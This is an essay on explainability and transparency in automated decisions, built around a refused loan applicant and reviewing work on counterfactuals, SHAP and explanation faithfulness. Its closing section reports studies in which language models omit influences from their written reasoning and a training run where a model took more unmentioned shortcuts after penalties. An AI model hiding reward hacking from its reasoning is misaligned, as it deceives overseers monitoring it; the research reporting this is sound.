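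### Challenging a decision that nobody can explain

Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute when nobody can follow how a system works. A person can challenge a bank's decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the bank reached it. A loan applicant could point out that she has never missed a payment and starts a better-paid job next month, which are reasons to lend to her regardless of how the system processed her figures. Some US courts have not let defendants cross-examine COMPAS as they could a human witness, and Walmsley finds this just as troubling as the program's opacity.

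He suggests several ways to make systems contestable. A person can review each output and overrule it. Developers can ask users during testing whether the system seems accurate and fair. The system can also learn from challenges, as a music service adjusts its recommendations when a listener rejects a song. He admits that this last idea works badly when the parties want different things, since almost every refused loan applicant would say the bank was wrong. Better signals might be how often reviewers overrule the system, or whether a borrower repaid despite a prediction of default. But repayment can't correct mistaken refusals, because the bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

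Human review therefore matters most to the applicant. Walmsley warns that reviewers may be slow and may add biases of their own. They may also not know when to overrule the machine. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment and consults a black-box model that recommends another. The model is more accurate than human doctors. The patient probably gets worse treatment if the doctor keeps to the original plan, but a doctor who defers does not learn what was wrong with it. A loan officer who hears the applicant's appeal is in much the same position, so a right to a hearing may be worth little if the officer cannot find out anything about the refusal.

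### Giving reasons that the network may not have used

One remedy is to give the officer reasons for the decision, whether or not the network relied on them. Lim and colleagues discuss a proposal by Muralidharan and colleagues for a "justifiable AI", in which a language model writes an argument that a black box's output is correct. Like the ISO/IEC draft, the proposal separates what caused a decision from what justifies it.

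Defenders of justifiability argue that it serves every purpose of transparency at least as well. They start from the fact that models mostly rely on proxies, which are facts that correlate with the things that matter. Suppose the network refused the applicant partly because of the make of her phone. A faithful explanation would report this, but it would not help the loan officer judge whether she is likely to repay. An argument from her income and debts would. Defenders extend the point to four purposes:

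- **Fairness.** Unequal treatment shows only across many decisions, and an auditor can look for it by checking whether the bank's stated justifications are consistent.
- **Planning.** The applicant may be unable to change what the network penalizes. If the officer rejects any refusal that lacks a good justification, she only has to meet reasonable lending standards.
- **Challenge.** The bank should reverse a decision that fails the proper standards, and how the network reached the decision does not determine whether it fails them.
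- **Trust.** An argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake somewhere, and a competent officer may notice it.

All this assumes an officer who reads the justification and is willing to reject the output. If the bank sends out the network's refusals automatically, the letters give reasons that nobody acted on. The fairness argument has a further problem, because the language model could cite a low balance to one woman, a short employment record to another and a high rent to a third. The letters would not conflict, even if the network refused all three because they were women. The auditor would do better to compare the refusals themselves.

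The argument about challenges is the hardest to accept. If the bank refused the applicant because of her ethnicity, most people would think she had a complaint, even if her income would have justified a refusal. Defenders of justifiability deny that the network's use of ethnicity is enough to make the decision unfair. They think it is unfair only if it fails some proper standard or the bank applies its standards inconsistently. Anyone who thinks that acting on a bad reason can itself wrong a person will reject this view.

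Lim and colleagues object that a machine for justifying decisions resembles a brilliant rhetorician hired to defend everything a doctor does. The rhetorician could have defended the opposite decision just as well, so the defence gives patients little reason for trust. They accept that a model which refused to defend bad decisions would be valuable, but wonder why a hospital would not then let that model make the recommendations. This second objection is less persuasive, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

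They also argue that doctors benefit from seeing how a model actually reached its advice. Suppose a model recommends a treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into why, learns that the ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a certain disease, and changes the plan. In a similar case from research, a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients showed that the outcomes were associated with creatinine, a substance doctors measure in blood tests. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding whom to treat with a form of life support.

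So a proxy can be a useful clue even when it is not a good reason. A loan officer who learned about the phone might discover that its make stands in for age, and would then have grounds to distrust the refusal. A justification written from the applicant's income and debts would not have led the officer to check. Lim and colleagues say that hospitals have one reason to prefer transparent models, but that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They do not claim that transparency is necessary. They limit the argument to medicine, and it applies only to models that people can follow and to highly faithful post hoc explanations.

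### Publishing what the system is for

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) approach justification from the position of society, or of a regulator acting for it. They object that a counterfactual explanation shows someone which facts counted in her case but does not justify the bank in judging people by those facts. It can also mislead, because an applicant who learns that she would have received the loan had she been of another race will suspect discrimination. But the designers may have included race to make the network's errors fairer between groups.

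Their alternative, design publicity, explains an algorithm by its purpose, much as one might explain a chair's shape by saying that its maker wanted it to be stable and comfortable. The bank would publish three things:

- the goal, such as limiting losses without making more mistakes about women than about men
- the translation of that goal into something measurable, such as counting borrowers as defaulting after three missed payments
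- the performance, meaning how far the network achieves the goal and how the bank tested it

The bank can publish all of this without anyone understanding the network's weights. Drawing on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, Loi and colleagues argue that if the goals are justifiable, the network achieves them to a justifiable degree and the bank uses it consistently, then every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction. If the bank refuses the applicant and she would have repaid, it made a mistake about her but did not treat her unjustly. Any lender will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid, and it would be odd to call each refusal an injustice.

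Design publicity does not help, however, when something goes wrong in a particular case. If the bank recorded the applicant's balance incorrectly, a report on the network's goals will not reveal the error. In a summary of *Transparency as design publicity*, published under the same title, Ganapini (2021) recommends keeping post hoc explanations for this kind of check. Vaassen (2022) also argues, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy if they can't see how they could affect its outcomes. The applicant would have qualified with a balance of $15,000, but she can't learn from the published goals that she needs to save another $11,000.

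### Whether the bank owes her consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus on how the bank decides rather than on what the applicant or the public can do with information. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties are both epistemic and practical, covering how the bank forms its view of the applicant and how it acts on that view. Automated decision-making sometimes breaches these duties, and Grant and colleagues think this weighs heavily against opaque systems.

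Even if the refusal was correct and a good justification exists, the bank may still have wronged the applicant if nobody there knows what counted against her. A teacher wrongs a student in the same way by grading an essay without reading it, even if the grade is right. Writing a justification afterwards would not repair this, and neither would publishing the network's weights. The bank might reply that it considered applicants like her when it chose and tested the network. That is enough only if considering a group counts as considering each person in it, which is doubtful when the decision matters a great deal to one person.

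### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Walmsley cites Zerilli and colleagues, who worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Humans are opaque too, as Lipton and Esposito noted. We judge a loan officer by whether she gives a good reason and applies it consistently, and defenders of justifiability propose the same test for machines.

The philosopher Uwe Peters, whom Lim and colleagues quote, replies that people tend to assume, often correctly, that those who give reasons also regulate their conduct by them. A bank officer who says that she refuses anyone with a balance under $10,000 has committed herself, and the next applicant can hold her to it. If a separate language model writes the bank's letters, nothing in a letter affects what the network decides next, so the same sentence is weaker evidence about future decisions when the model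 writes it. It is also reasonable to ask for more evidence where more is available, since a bank can run a network on a thousand altered applications but cannot do this with an officer. The double-standard argument still succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of how a network works, because no human decision-maker could meet that demand.

### How strong a duty of explicability is

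Scott Robbins argued in 2019 against a general principle of explicability. He held that explanations serve meaningful human control, so the person who uses the algorithm needs them, not the person it affects. Cheon reports Robbins's example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused her because her debts were too high for her income. She can't judge whether that was a good reason without some knowledge of lending. Walmsley also credits Robbins with the point that requiring people to understand every pattern could defeat the purpose of machine learning.

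Cheon answers that explanations serve purposes other than control. Applicants need them for their trust in the decision to be warranted, though an explanation may not be enough by itself. Even without expertise in lending, an applicant would also notice from the explanation if the bank had counted one of her debts twice. Cheon therefore thinks that explanations are owed to both loan officers and applicants, but only as a prima facie duty, one that binds unless a stronger consideration overrides it. Accuracy might override it in medical diagnosis, and speed might in an emergency. A bank that takes several days to decide on a loan has little basis for citing urgency, and if it cites accuracy, it should first test a simpler model, as Rudin proposes.

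Robbins has since become more sceptical, arguing in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) that post hoc explanations have no ethical value. If doctors can verify an output, as when a biopsy confirms that a mole is cancerous, they don't need an explanation to check it. If nobody can verify the output, as with the choice of the best job candidate, people have to evaluate the considerations behind it, and a post hoc method cannot reliably reveal them. He compares the method to an outside committee that guesses a hiring committee's reasons without speaking to it. He recommends avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required.

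This is a good reason not to treat a feature attribution as proof that the network's decision did not depend on race, since some combination of other inputs may act as a proxy for race. But the conclusion is too broad, because the bank can verify counterfactuals and the applicant can use them to plan.

### What remains of the question

If transparency and explainability matter only as means, the bank has to work out its obligations by asking what justification and challenge each require. Deciding whether the published network counts as "transparent" does not settle what those obligations are.

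| Purpose | What people need | Must anyone explain the network's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrongly recorded balance | The figures the bank used | No |
| Find out whether the bank refuses more women than similar men | Many past decisions, or access to the network | No |
| Judge whether the lending policy is acceptable | Its goals, measures and test results | No, according to Loi and colleagues |
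| Learn how to qualify next time | An accurate counterfactual | Yes, but only in part |
| Object to the reason for the refusal | A faithful account of that reason | Yes, unless only the justification matters |

People who define transparency differently could agree on every row of the table. If they disagreed about justifiability, they would disagree about the last row, but that dispute would be about ethics rather than the definition of transparency. The definition still matters when a guideline or law demands "transparency" without stating its purpose.

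## What an explanation must provide

People who disagree about how explainability relates to transparency often have different kinds of explanation in mind. When a bank uses a neural network to refuse someone a loan, a letter that mentions "a range of factors" is an explanation of sorts, and so is a full account of how the network learned from past loans, but the applicant could not use them in the same way.

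Whether an explanation can make a system more transparent depends on what "transparent" means. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "transparency" both for a property of an AI system and for the situation of those who want to know about it. A letter explaining a decision to an applicant doesn't increase transparency in the first sense, which is Lipton's, because it doesn't change the system. It can increase transparency in the second sense by changing what the applicant knows. The remaining question is what the letter has to contain.

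### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose that an explainable system should satisfy four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
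- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter that gives the applicant's star sign as the reason for the refusal would satisfy it. The meaningful principle rules out letters she can't understand, but not false ones. A letter that gives her balance as the reason, when her postcode led the network to refuse her, satisfies both principles, just as it passed Esposito's test. Only the explanation accuracy principle rules it out. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a bank can correctly explain a mistaken refusal.

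Accuracy and meaning can conflict. A neuroscientist describing a new finding to a colleague will include details that would confuse an undergraduate, so the simpler version omits part of the truth. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the required level of detail vary with the audience. That is sensible, but it gives the bank some room to leave out an embarrassing factor and call the omission a simplification.

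Their example of knowledge limits is a program that identifies birds. It should report that it found no bird in a photo of an apple, and that it cannot identify the species in a blurred photo of a bird. A network trained only on salaried borrowers should likewise decline to score a self-employed one. The principle limits when the system should answer, but it does not address how far an explanation of the answer applies.

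Phillips and colleagues also assessed human explanations against the four principles, and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for selections they had never made. A loan officer's reasons might therefore fail the accuracy principle too, but that doesn't make a false letter any more useful to the applicant.

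### Contrast and selection

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller argues that researchers in explainable AI have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that a list of causes is not by itself an explanation.

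One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. In his example, a program labels a picture "spider", and a user asks why the label isn't "beetle". The answer can be that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning the number of eyes. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes that this often makes explaining easier, because one needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause of the event.

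That is encouraging for the bank, since nobody could list everything in the network that contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual explanation gives a difference between the refused application and a successful one, so *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes such explanations as contrastive. But the applicant may want a different contrast. If she wants to know why the bank refused her but lent to a colleague on the same salary, learning that a higher balance would have helped may not answer her question.

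Most people also want an explanation to give only one or two reasons, but a SHAP explanation of the network would contain several hundred numbers. Someone has to choose which reasons to give, and Miller warns that human biases influence the choice. He adds that people find statistics unsatisfying without a cause that explains them. For example, "Applicants with low balances often default" is a poor explanation unless it includes a cause, such as that these applicants have nothing to fall back on if they lose their jobs.

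Finally, explanation is social. It happens in something like a conversation, and a good explainer considers what the other person already believes. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way exchange. Language models now converse easily, but a chatbot's answers to the applicant's questions about the network can be only as accurate as the information it has about the network.

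These qualities make an explanation easier to understand and more relevant, but they don't make it true. The letter about her balance is false even though it is contrastive, short and causal, and the bank could discuss it with her at length.

### The right level for the audience

An explanation can also be accurate but answer a different question from the one its recipient asked. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) borrows a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what the system does and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, for example, adds up prices because customers owe the total. It adds the digits column by column, carrying as needed, and it can do this with either gears or a chip. The paper uses these levels to distinguish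 the kinds of knowledge that different stakeholders need.

The applicant mostly needs to know what the network does with her figures and why the bank wants it to do that. An engineer who has to repair the network also needs to know the procedure it follows. "Why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller attributes to Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. An account of how the network turned the applicant's figures into a refusal answers "how come?", and the bank's published goals answer "what for?".

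*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), which concerns computing in science, divides transparency in a similar way. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. (Walmsley uses "functional transparency" more broadly, for anything about a system's inner workings.) The paper recommends aiming for whichever form is most useful for the task.

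Even the bank's old scoring rule can have one of these forms without the others. The applicant may understand the rule, but a programmer may have mistyped a number, so the program multiplies income by 0.2 instead of 2. Or the code may be correct, but a faulty data transfer turns a balance of $14,000 into $1,400. Either error could cause a refusal that the rule does not explain. So an inherently interpretable model does not guarantee that people can understand every decision the bank makes with it.

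### Whether the explanation must come from the model itself

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* favours introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, for only some uses. It also sorts explanations by depth. A shallow explanation names the inputs that mattered, a fuller one describes how the model used them, and the deepest traces the model's behaviour back to its training.

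How much an explanation must provide depends on the application. If a service robot takes the long way round a building, its user may be content with a plausible account, and the paper suggests that an acceptable story may be better than the true one. Investigators and people checking compliance need the true reason and how the system's training produced it. Someone refused a loan also needs the true reason, because they may rely on it for years or take it to a lawyer.

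Yet an introspective explanation is not always a good one. The paper acknowledges that a printout of every weight and activation in a network is introspective in a sense, but useless. Nor is introspection necessary for a true explanation, since a counterfactual can be true even if the bank found it by testing the network from outside. But outside testing cannot easily reveal where such an explanation stops holding. According to the paper, there is generally no way to find out except to test more cases.

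### Advice that is correct but misleading

This matters once the applicant acts on the advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused applicant with the same age, income and balance. Her bank suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000, a correct counterfactual. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

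Her plan assumes that additional savings or income can't hurt, which Günther and colleagues call monotonicity. It assumes that the advice will still hold if other facts about her, such as her age, change slightly. They call this stability of the counterfactual. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people like her, which they call stability around the input.

She would be nearly right under the old scoring rule, because more savings or income always raises the score and age doesn't affect it. The advice would be slightly off for someone with the same balance and an income of $45,000, who would need another $11,000 in savings rather than $10,000, but anyone who has the rule can calculate the right amount.

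A complex model could break all three assumptions:

| What she assumes | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| More savings also suffice | Accept her with $14,000 but refuse her with $16,000 |
| The advice still holds in two years | Accept her at 32 with $14,000 but refuse her at 34 with the same balance |
| The advice fits similar people | Refuse a 31-year-old who earns $48,000, whether he has $4,000 or $14,000 |

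None of this contradicts the bank's advice, which concerns only one altered application, with the same age, the same income and a balance of $14,000. A model can acquire such pockets if it is fitted too closely to past records, for instance because a few borrowers with balances of about $16,000 happened to default.

The applicant is hypothetical, but Günther and colleagues show the same problem in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on Californian census data to predict whether people have high incomes. In one case, a person who worked longer hours than the counterfactual recommended would get the unfavourable prediction again. They concede that a bank may be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but argue that the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the bank uses one.

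They propose that the provider of an explanation add an Explanation Card stating which conclusions the recipient may draw. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. A larger deposit also works, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account. This warning is valuable because few people would guess that opening one could lead to a loan being refused. The card adds that housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. It also describes the similar applicants to whom the advice applies.

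The bank can read these limits off a decision tree, since the questions on the path to acceptance define the region where the advice holds. A neural network has no such path, so the bank would have to prove that the network accepts every application in the region, or test many of them and risk missing some that it refuses. The proposal is therefore easiest to carry out for models such as decision trees, where it is least needed. Günther and colleagues also leave user studies to future work, so it is not yet known whether applicants draw better conclusions with a card than without one.

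### Informativeness

Behind the cards is a mathematical idea from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's behaviour that the recipient couldn't infer from the decision alone. In the loan case, the definition works as follows:

1. List all the models the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows.
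2. Keep those that give her the output she received, and call this set P.
3. From P, keep the models for which the bank's explanation would also be correct, and call this set E.
4. Draw a random sample of other applicants, and compare the patterns of outputs that the models in P and in E could give them.

An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, E has a positive chance of allowing fewer patterns than P. "The network refused you because its output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no patterns and so E is the same as P.

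Counterfactuals are uninformative in this sense if the bank might be using any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. Such a model can refuse the applicant with $4,000, accept her with $14,000, and treat any finite list of other people in any way. No finite number of further counterfactuals helps. But if the applicant knows that the model is a tree at most K questions deep, she knows it has at most 2ᴷ endpoints. The counterfactual uses up one of them, so the model has less freedom in how it treats everyone else.

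A card can make the counterfactual informative without any such limit on the model. If the bank guarantees that its advice holds throughout a region, the guarantee also determines the decisions on any other applicants who fall within it. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only people who match the applicant in every respect except a larger balance, and a random sample will almost never include one.

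Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful in high-stakes settings. This seems right for planning, since the applicant will never reapply with every other fact unchanged. But the requirement is too strict for some complaints. If changing only her postcode turns the refusal into a loan, her postcode made a difference in her own case, whatever the network does with other people. The definition of informativeness also counts only models that an explanation rules out with certainty. A person who guesses that $16,000 is at least as good as $14,000 may well be right, but Günther and colleagues leave such probable inferences to future work.

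### Reading SHAP values as effects

SHAP values can lead to a similar mistake. If an input has a large negative share, people naturally conclude that raising it would help. In general, that conclusion is safe only for an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. The old scoring rule is additive, so raising the applicant's balance, which had a share of −8, to the average of $12,000 would add exactly 8 points to her score.

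Now suppose that the effect of a balance depends on income. For simplicity, one applicant with average figures again stands in for all the others. At the average income, reducing the balance from the average to that of the applicant being scored lowers the score by 10 points. At her own income, the same change raises the score by 2. SHAP averages the effect of changing the balance before income and the effect of changing it after, so her balance gets a share of (−10 + 2) ÷ 2 = −4. The negative share suggests that she should save more, but raising her balance to the average would lower her score by 2 points.

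Günther and colleagues found such a reversal in a model that predicts heart disease. Among a group of similar patients, the SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age. Yet when they raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. A change in age can also change the SHAP values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the values for age does not show this.

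They don't expect real models to be additive everywhere, so their card for SHAP checks a small neighbourhood. It takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor should read the SHAP values as the rough effect of age only if the two lines are close together.

Suppose that in some neighbourhood the variance left in each SHAP value, once its own input is fixed, averages at most ε. Then an additive model can approximate the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. For a network with 300 inputs, d² is 90,000, so the bound is of little use unless ε is tiny. Even exact additivity does not make SHAP informative. If nothing limits how sharply each term can jump, the SHAP value for a balance of $4,000 gives no reliable information about a balance of $5,000.

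### A test for whole models

One way to avoid these problems is to explain the whole model. People usually rely on intuition when they call decision trees and regression models inherently explainable. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a criterion that others can check. It requires someone to divide the model into parts, make an understandable claim about what each part does, and support that claim with evidence the audience accepts. They must then do the same for how the parts combine, until the claims cover the whole model.

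For the scoring rule, the claims would be that every $10,000 of income adds 2 points, that every $1,000 of balance adds 1 point, and that the bank lends if the total is at least 24. The formula is the evidence for these claims. Decision trees also pass, because each path is a claim and exactly one path applies to each applicant.

Each coefficient in a regression with 10,000 inputs is easy to describe, but saying that they all add up doesn't give anyone an overall picture. Such a model probably can't be explained adequately unless its inputs fall into meaningful groups. Merry and colleagues use groups to explain PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. They describe its 12 predictors one by one, combine them into four groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and then explain how the groups produce the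 risk estimate.

Merry and colleagues expect most densely connected neural networks to fail their criterion. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and a single output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶ sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. Searching these blindly is hopeless, but a guided search may still work, just as mathematicians find some proofs among countless possible ones. Merry and colleagues mention research that identifies working "circuits" inside language models. They also present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

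The criterion exposes a weakness of feature attributions, which Merry and colleagues treat as possible evidence rather than explanations. These are lists of numbers, so the reader has to supply the claim about what the model does. The criterion doesn't settle whether an explanation is useful to a particular person.

### When an explanation makes a system more transparent

Hayes and colleagues' definition of transparency requires information that the applicant can understand and that is enough for her purpose. A false explanation gives her no information about the network, even if it satisfies her. An explanation must therefore be accurate and intelligible, whatever her purpose, or the network remains as opaque to her as before.

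What else she needs depends on what she wants to do. If she plans to reapply, the bank must also tell her the limits of its advice, because otherwise she could save for two years to reach the $14,000 target and still be refused. If she suspects that the bank penalized her postcode, one accurate contrast may be enough for her to start a complaint. Neither purpose requires an introspective explanation, although an engineer who has to correct the network will probably need one. A single letter, however good, is of little use to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general.

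The bank can meet all her conditions without being transparent in the disclosure sense, but good explanations still reveal part of the model, as with the hidden scoring rule. A card reveals more than an ordinary letter because it identifies a whole region of applications that the model accepts. The bank also reveals more of its lending policy as it states more precisely where its advice holds.

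## Whether explanations are accurate and whether people understand them

Researchers can test how often real explanations are false or unintelligible, and their results bear on both main fears in the dispute. If explanations are often inaccurate, a bank can explain its decisions without disclosing how it really makes them. A bank can also disclose everything and still leave people unable to understand its decisions, if they often can't use the information they are given.

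Most tests of whether an explanation accurately describes what a network did are indirect. A direct test would require the researcher to know already what the network did, which would make the explanation unnecessary.

### Explanations of a scrambled network

A simple way to test an explanation is to erase what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are feature attributions for pictures, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led a network to choose a label such as "bird". The researchers replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, layer by layer, until all the weights were random. A map that reflected what a network had learned should have changed a great deal.

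The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained network. People had found them convincing because they expected the evidence for a bird to be along its outlines.

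In the maps from two other methods, the bird's shape remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the numbers, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the originals. Anyone who judged the maps by eye could have missed the change in signs.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess the labels of new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures, although the networks had learned no real connection between pictures and labels.

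The bank could run the same check on its letters. If it scrambles the network's weights and the letter still gives the applicant's balance as the reason, the letter does not depend on the network. The check can only expose a bad method, because a letter whose reason changes depends on the network somehow but may still describe it inaccurately.

### Methods that disagree

Researchers can also apply several explanation methods to the same decision and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards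 the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six explanation methods on four datasets, including COMPAS records and the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data, which have 20 inputs, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. These results suggest that the methods may also disagree strongly about a bank's neural network with several hundred inputs.

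Krishna and colleagues suggest that, as models become more complex, different methods may produce "differently false explanations". That may be so, but disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the explanations is false. The bank's old scoring rule is as simple as a model can be, and three standard calculations still give different pictures of the same refusal:

| Calculation | Income | Balance |
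|---|---|---|
| Gradient: points added by one more unit of the input | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input: points the input contributes to the score of 14 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| SHAP: points gained or lost compared with the average applicant | −4 | −8 |

Income has the larger number in the first two rows, and balance has the larger number in the third. Both inputs help the applicant in the second row and hurt her in the third. Every number is correct because each row measures something different. These differences probably explain part of what Krishna and colleagues found. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, but both disagreed strongly with gradient times input.

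Banks rarely say in their letters which question they are answering. A bank can therefore blame whichever factor it prefers, using the second row to call income the most important factor in the applicant's score or the third row to call savings the most important. Busuioc and colleagues worried about this freedom to choose.

Experts are not much better at choosing between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 people, roughly half academics and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Research that Günther and colleagues cite shows that an organization can also deliberately make explanations look harmless.

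### How faithful SHAP explanations are

The most recent large test covers only SHAP. SHAP has to estimate what the model would have done without a given input, for example by setting that input to zero or to the average, or by drawing a value from other people's records. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they do this. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

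They measured faithfulness partly by deletion. A program removes the inputs one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty should rise quickly if the explanation has picked out the inputs that matter. Another test, insertion, puts the inputs back in the same order and records how quickly the model's confidence recovers.

No version did best on every test. The version that sets missing inputs to zero did best on deletion, though the gaps between versions were small compared with the variation across datasets. The version that compares each case only with cases that received a particular kind of output did best on insertion but ranked sixth of eight on deletion. So a bank that advertises its version of SHAP as the most faithful may just have picked a favourable test.

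Exact SHAP values also take too long to compute, so the researchers trained a fast model to estimate them and compared its estimates with a much slower calculation. Estimates from the best two versions of the model matched the slower calculation on the most important input about 90% of the time, but those from the worst version matched only 53% of the time. The researchers consider the estimates good overall, but a refusal letter often gives only one main reason. With the worst version, that reason would differ from the one in the slower calculation almost half the time.

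This evidence supports the critics who say that a company can explain a decision without disclosing how its system made it. It also supports Rudin, because the problems arise with post hoc attributions, which she wants lenders to do without. It is weaker evidence against counterfactuals, which an auditor can check by running the network.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a bank used one to assess loan applications and sent each applicant the reasoning about her case. This seems to be what defenders of explanation want, since the reasons are in plain language and appear to come from the process that made the decision. The applicant could read them as she would a loan officer's notes.

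Researchers can test such reasoning fairly directly by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

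In most cases, then, the written reasoning left out what had changed the answer. It would be as if the bank added the applicant's postcode to her file, the decision changed from approval to refusal, and the written reasons referred only to her balance.

Those models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones, and training can make it worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

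According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

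If we assume that the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features of the solutions, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

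This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google considers this an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A bank could make the same mistake with good intentions. If it finds that its model's reasons sometimes mention postcodes and trains the model until they no longer do, the model may still use postcodes without mentioning them. Lipton saw this danger in tuning explanations until they satisfy people, and the Google run comes very close to demonstrating it.

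Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that some models have considerable control over what their reasoning contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

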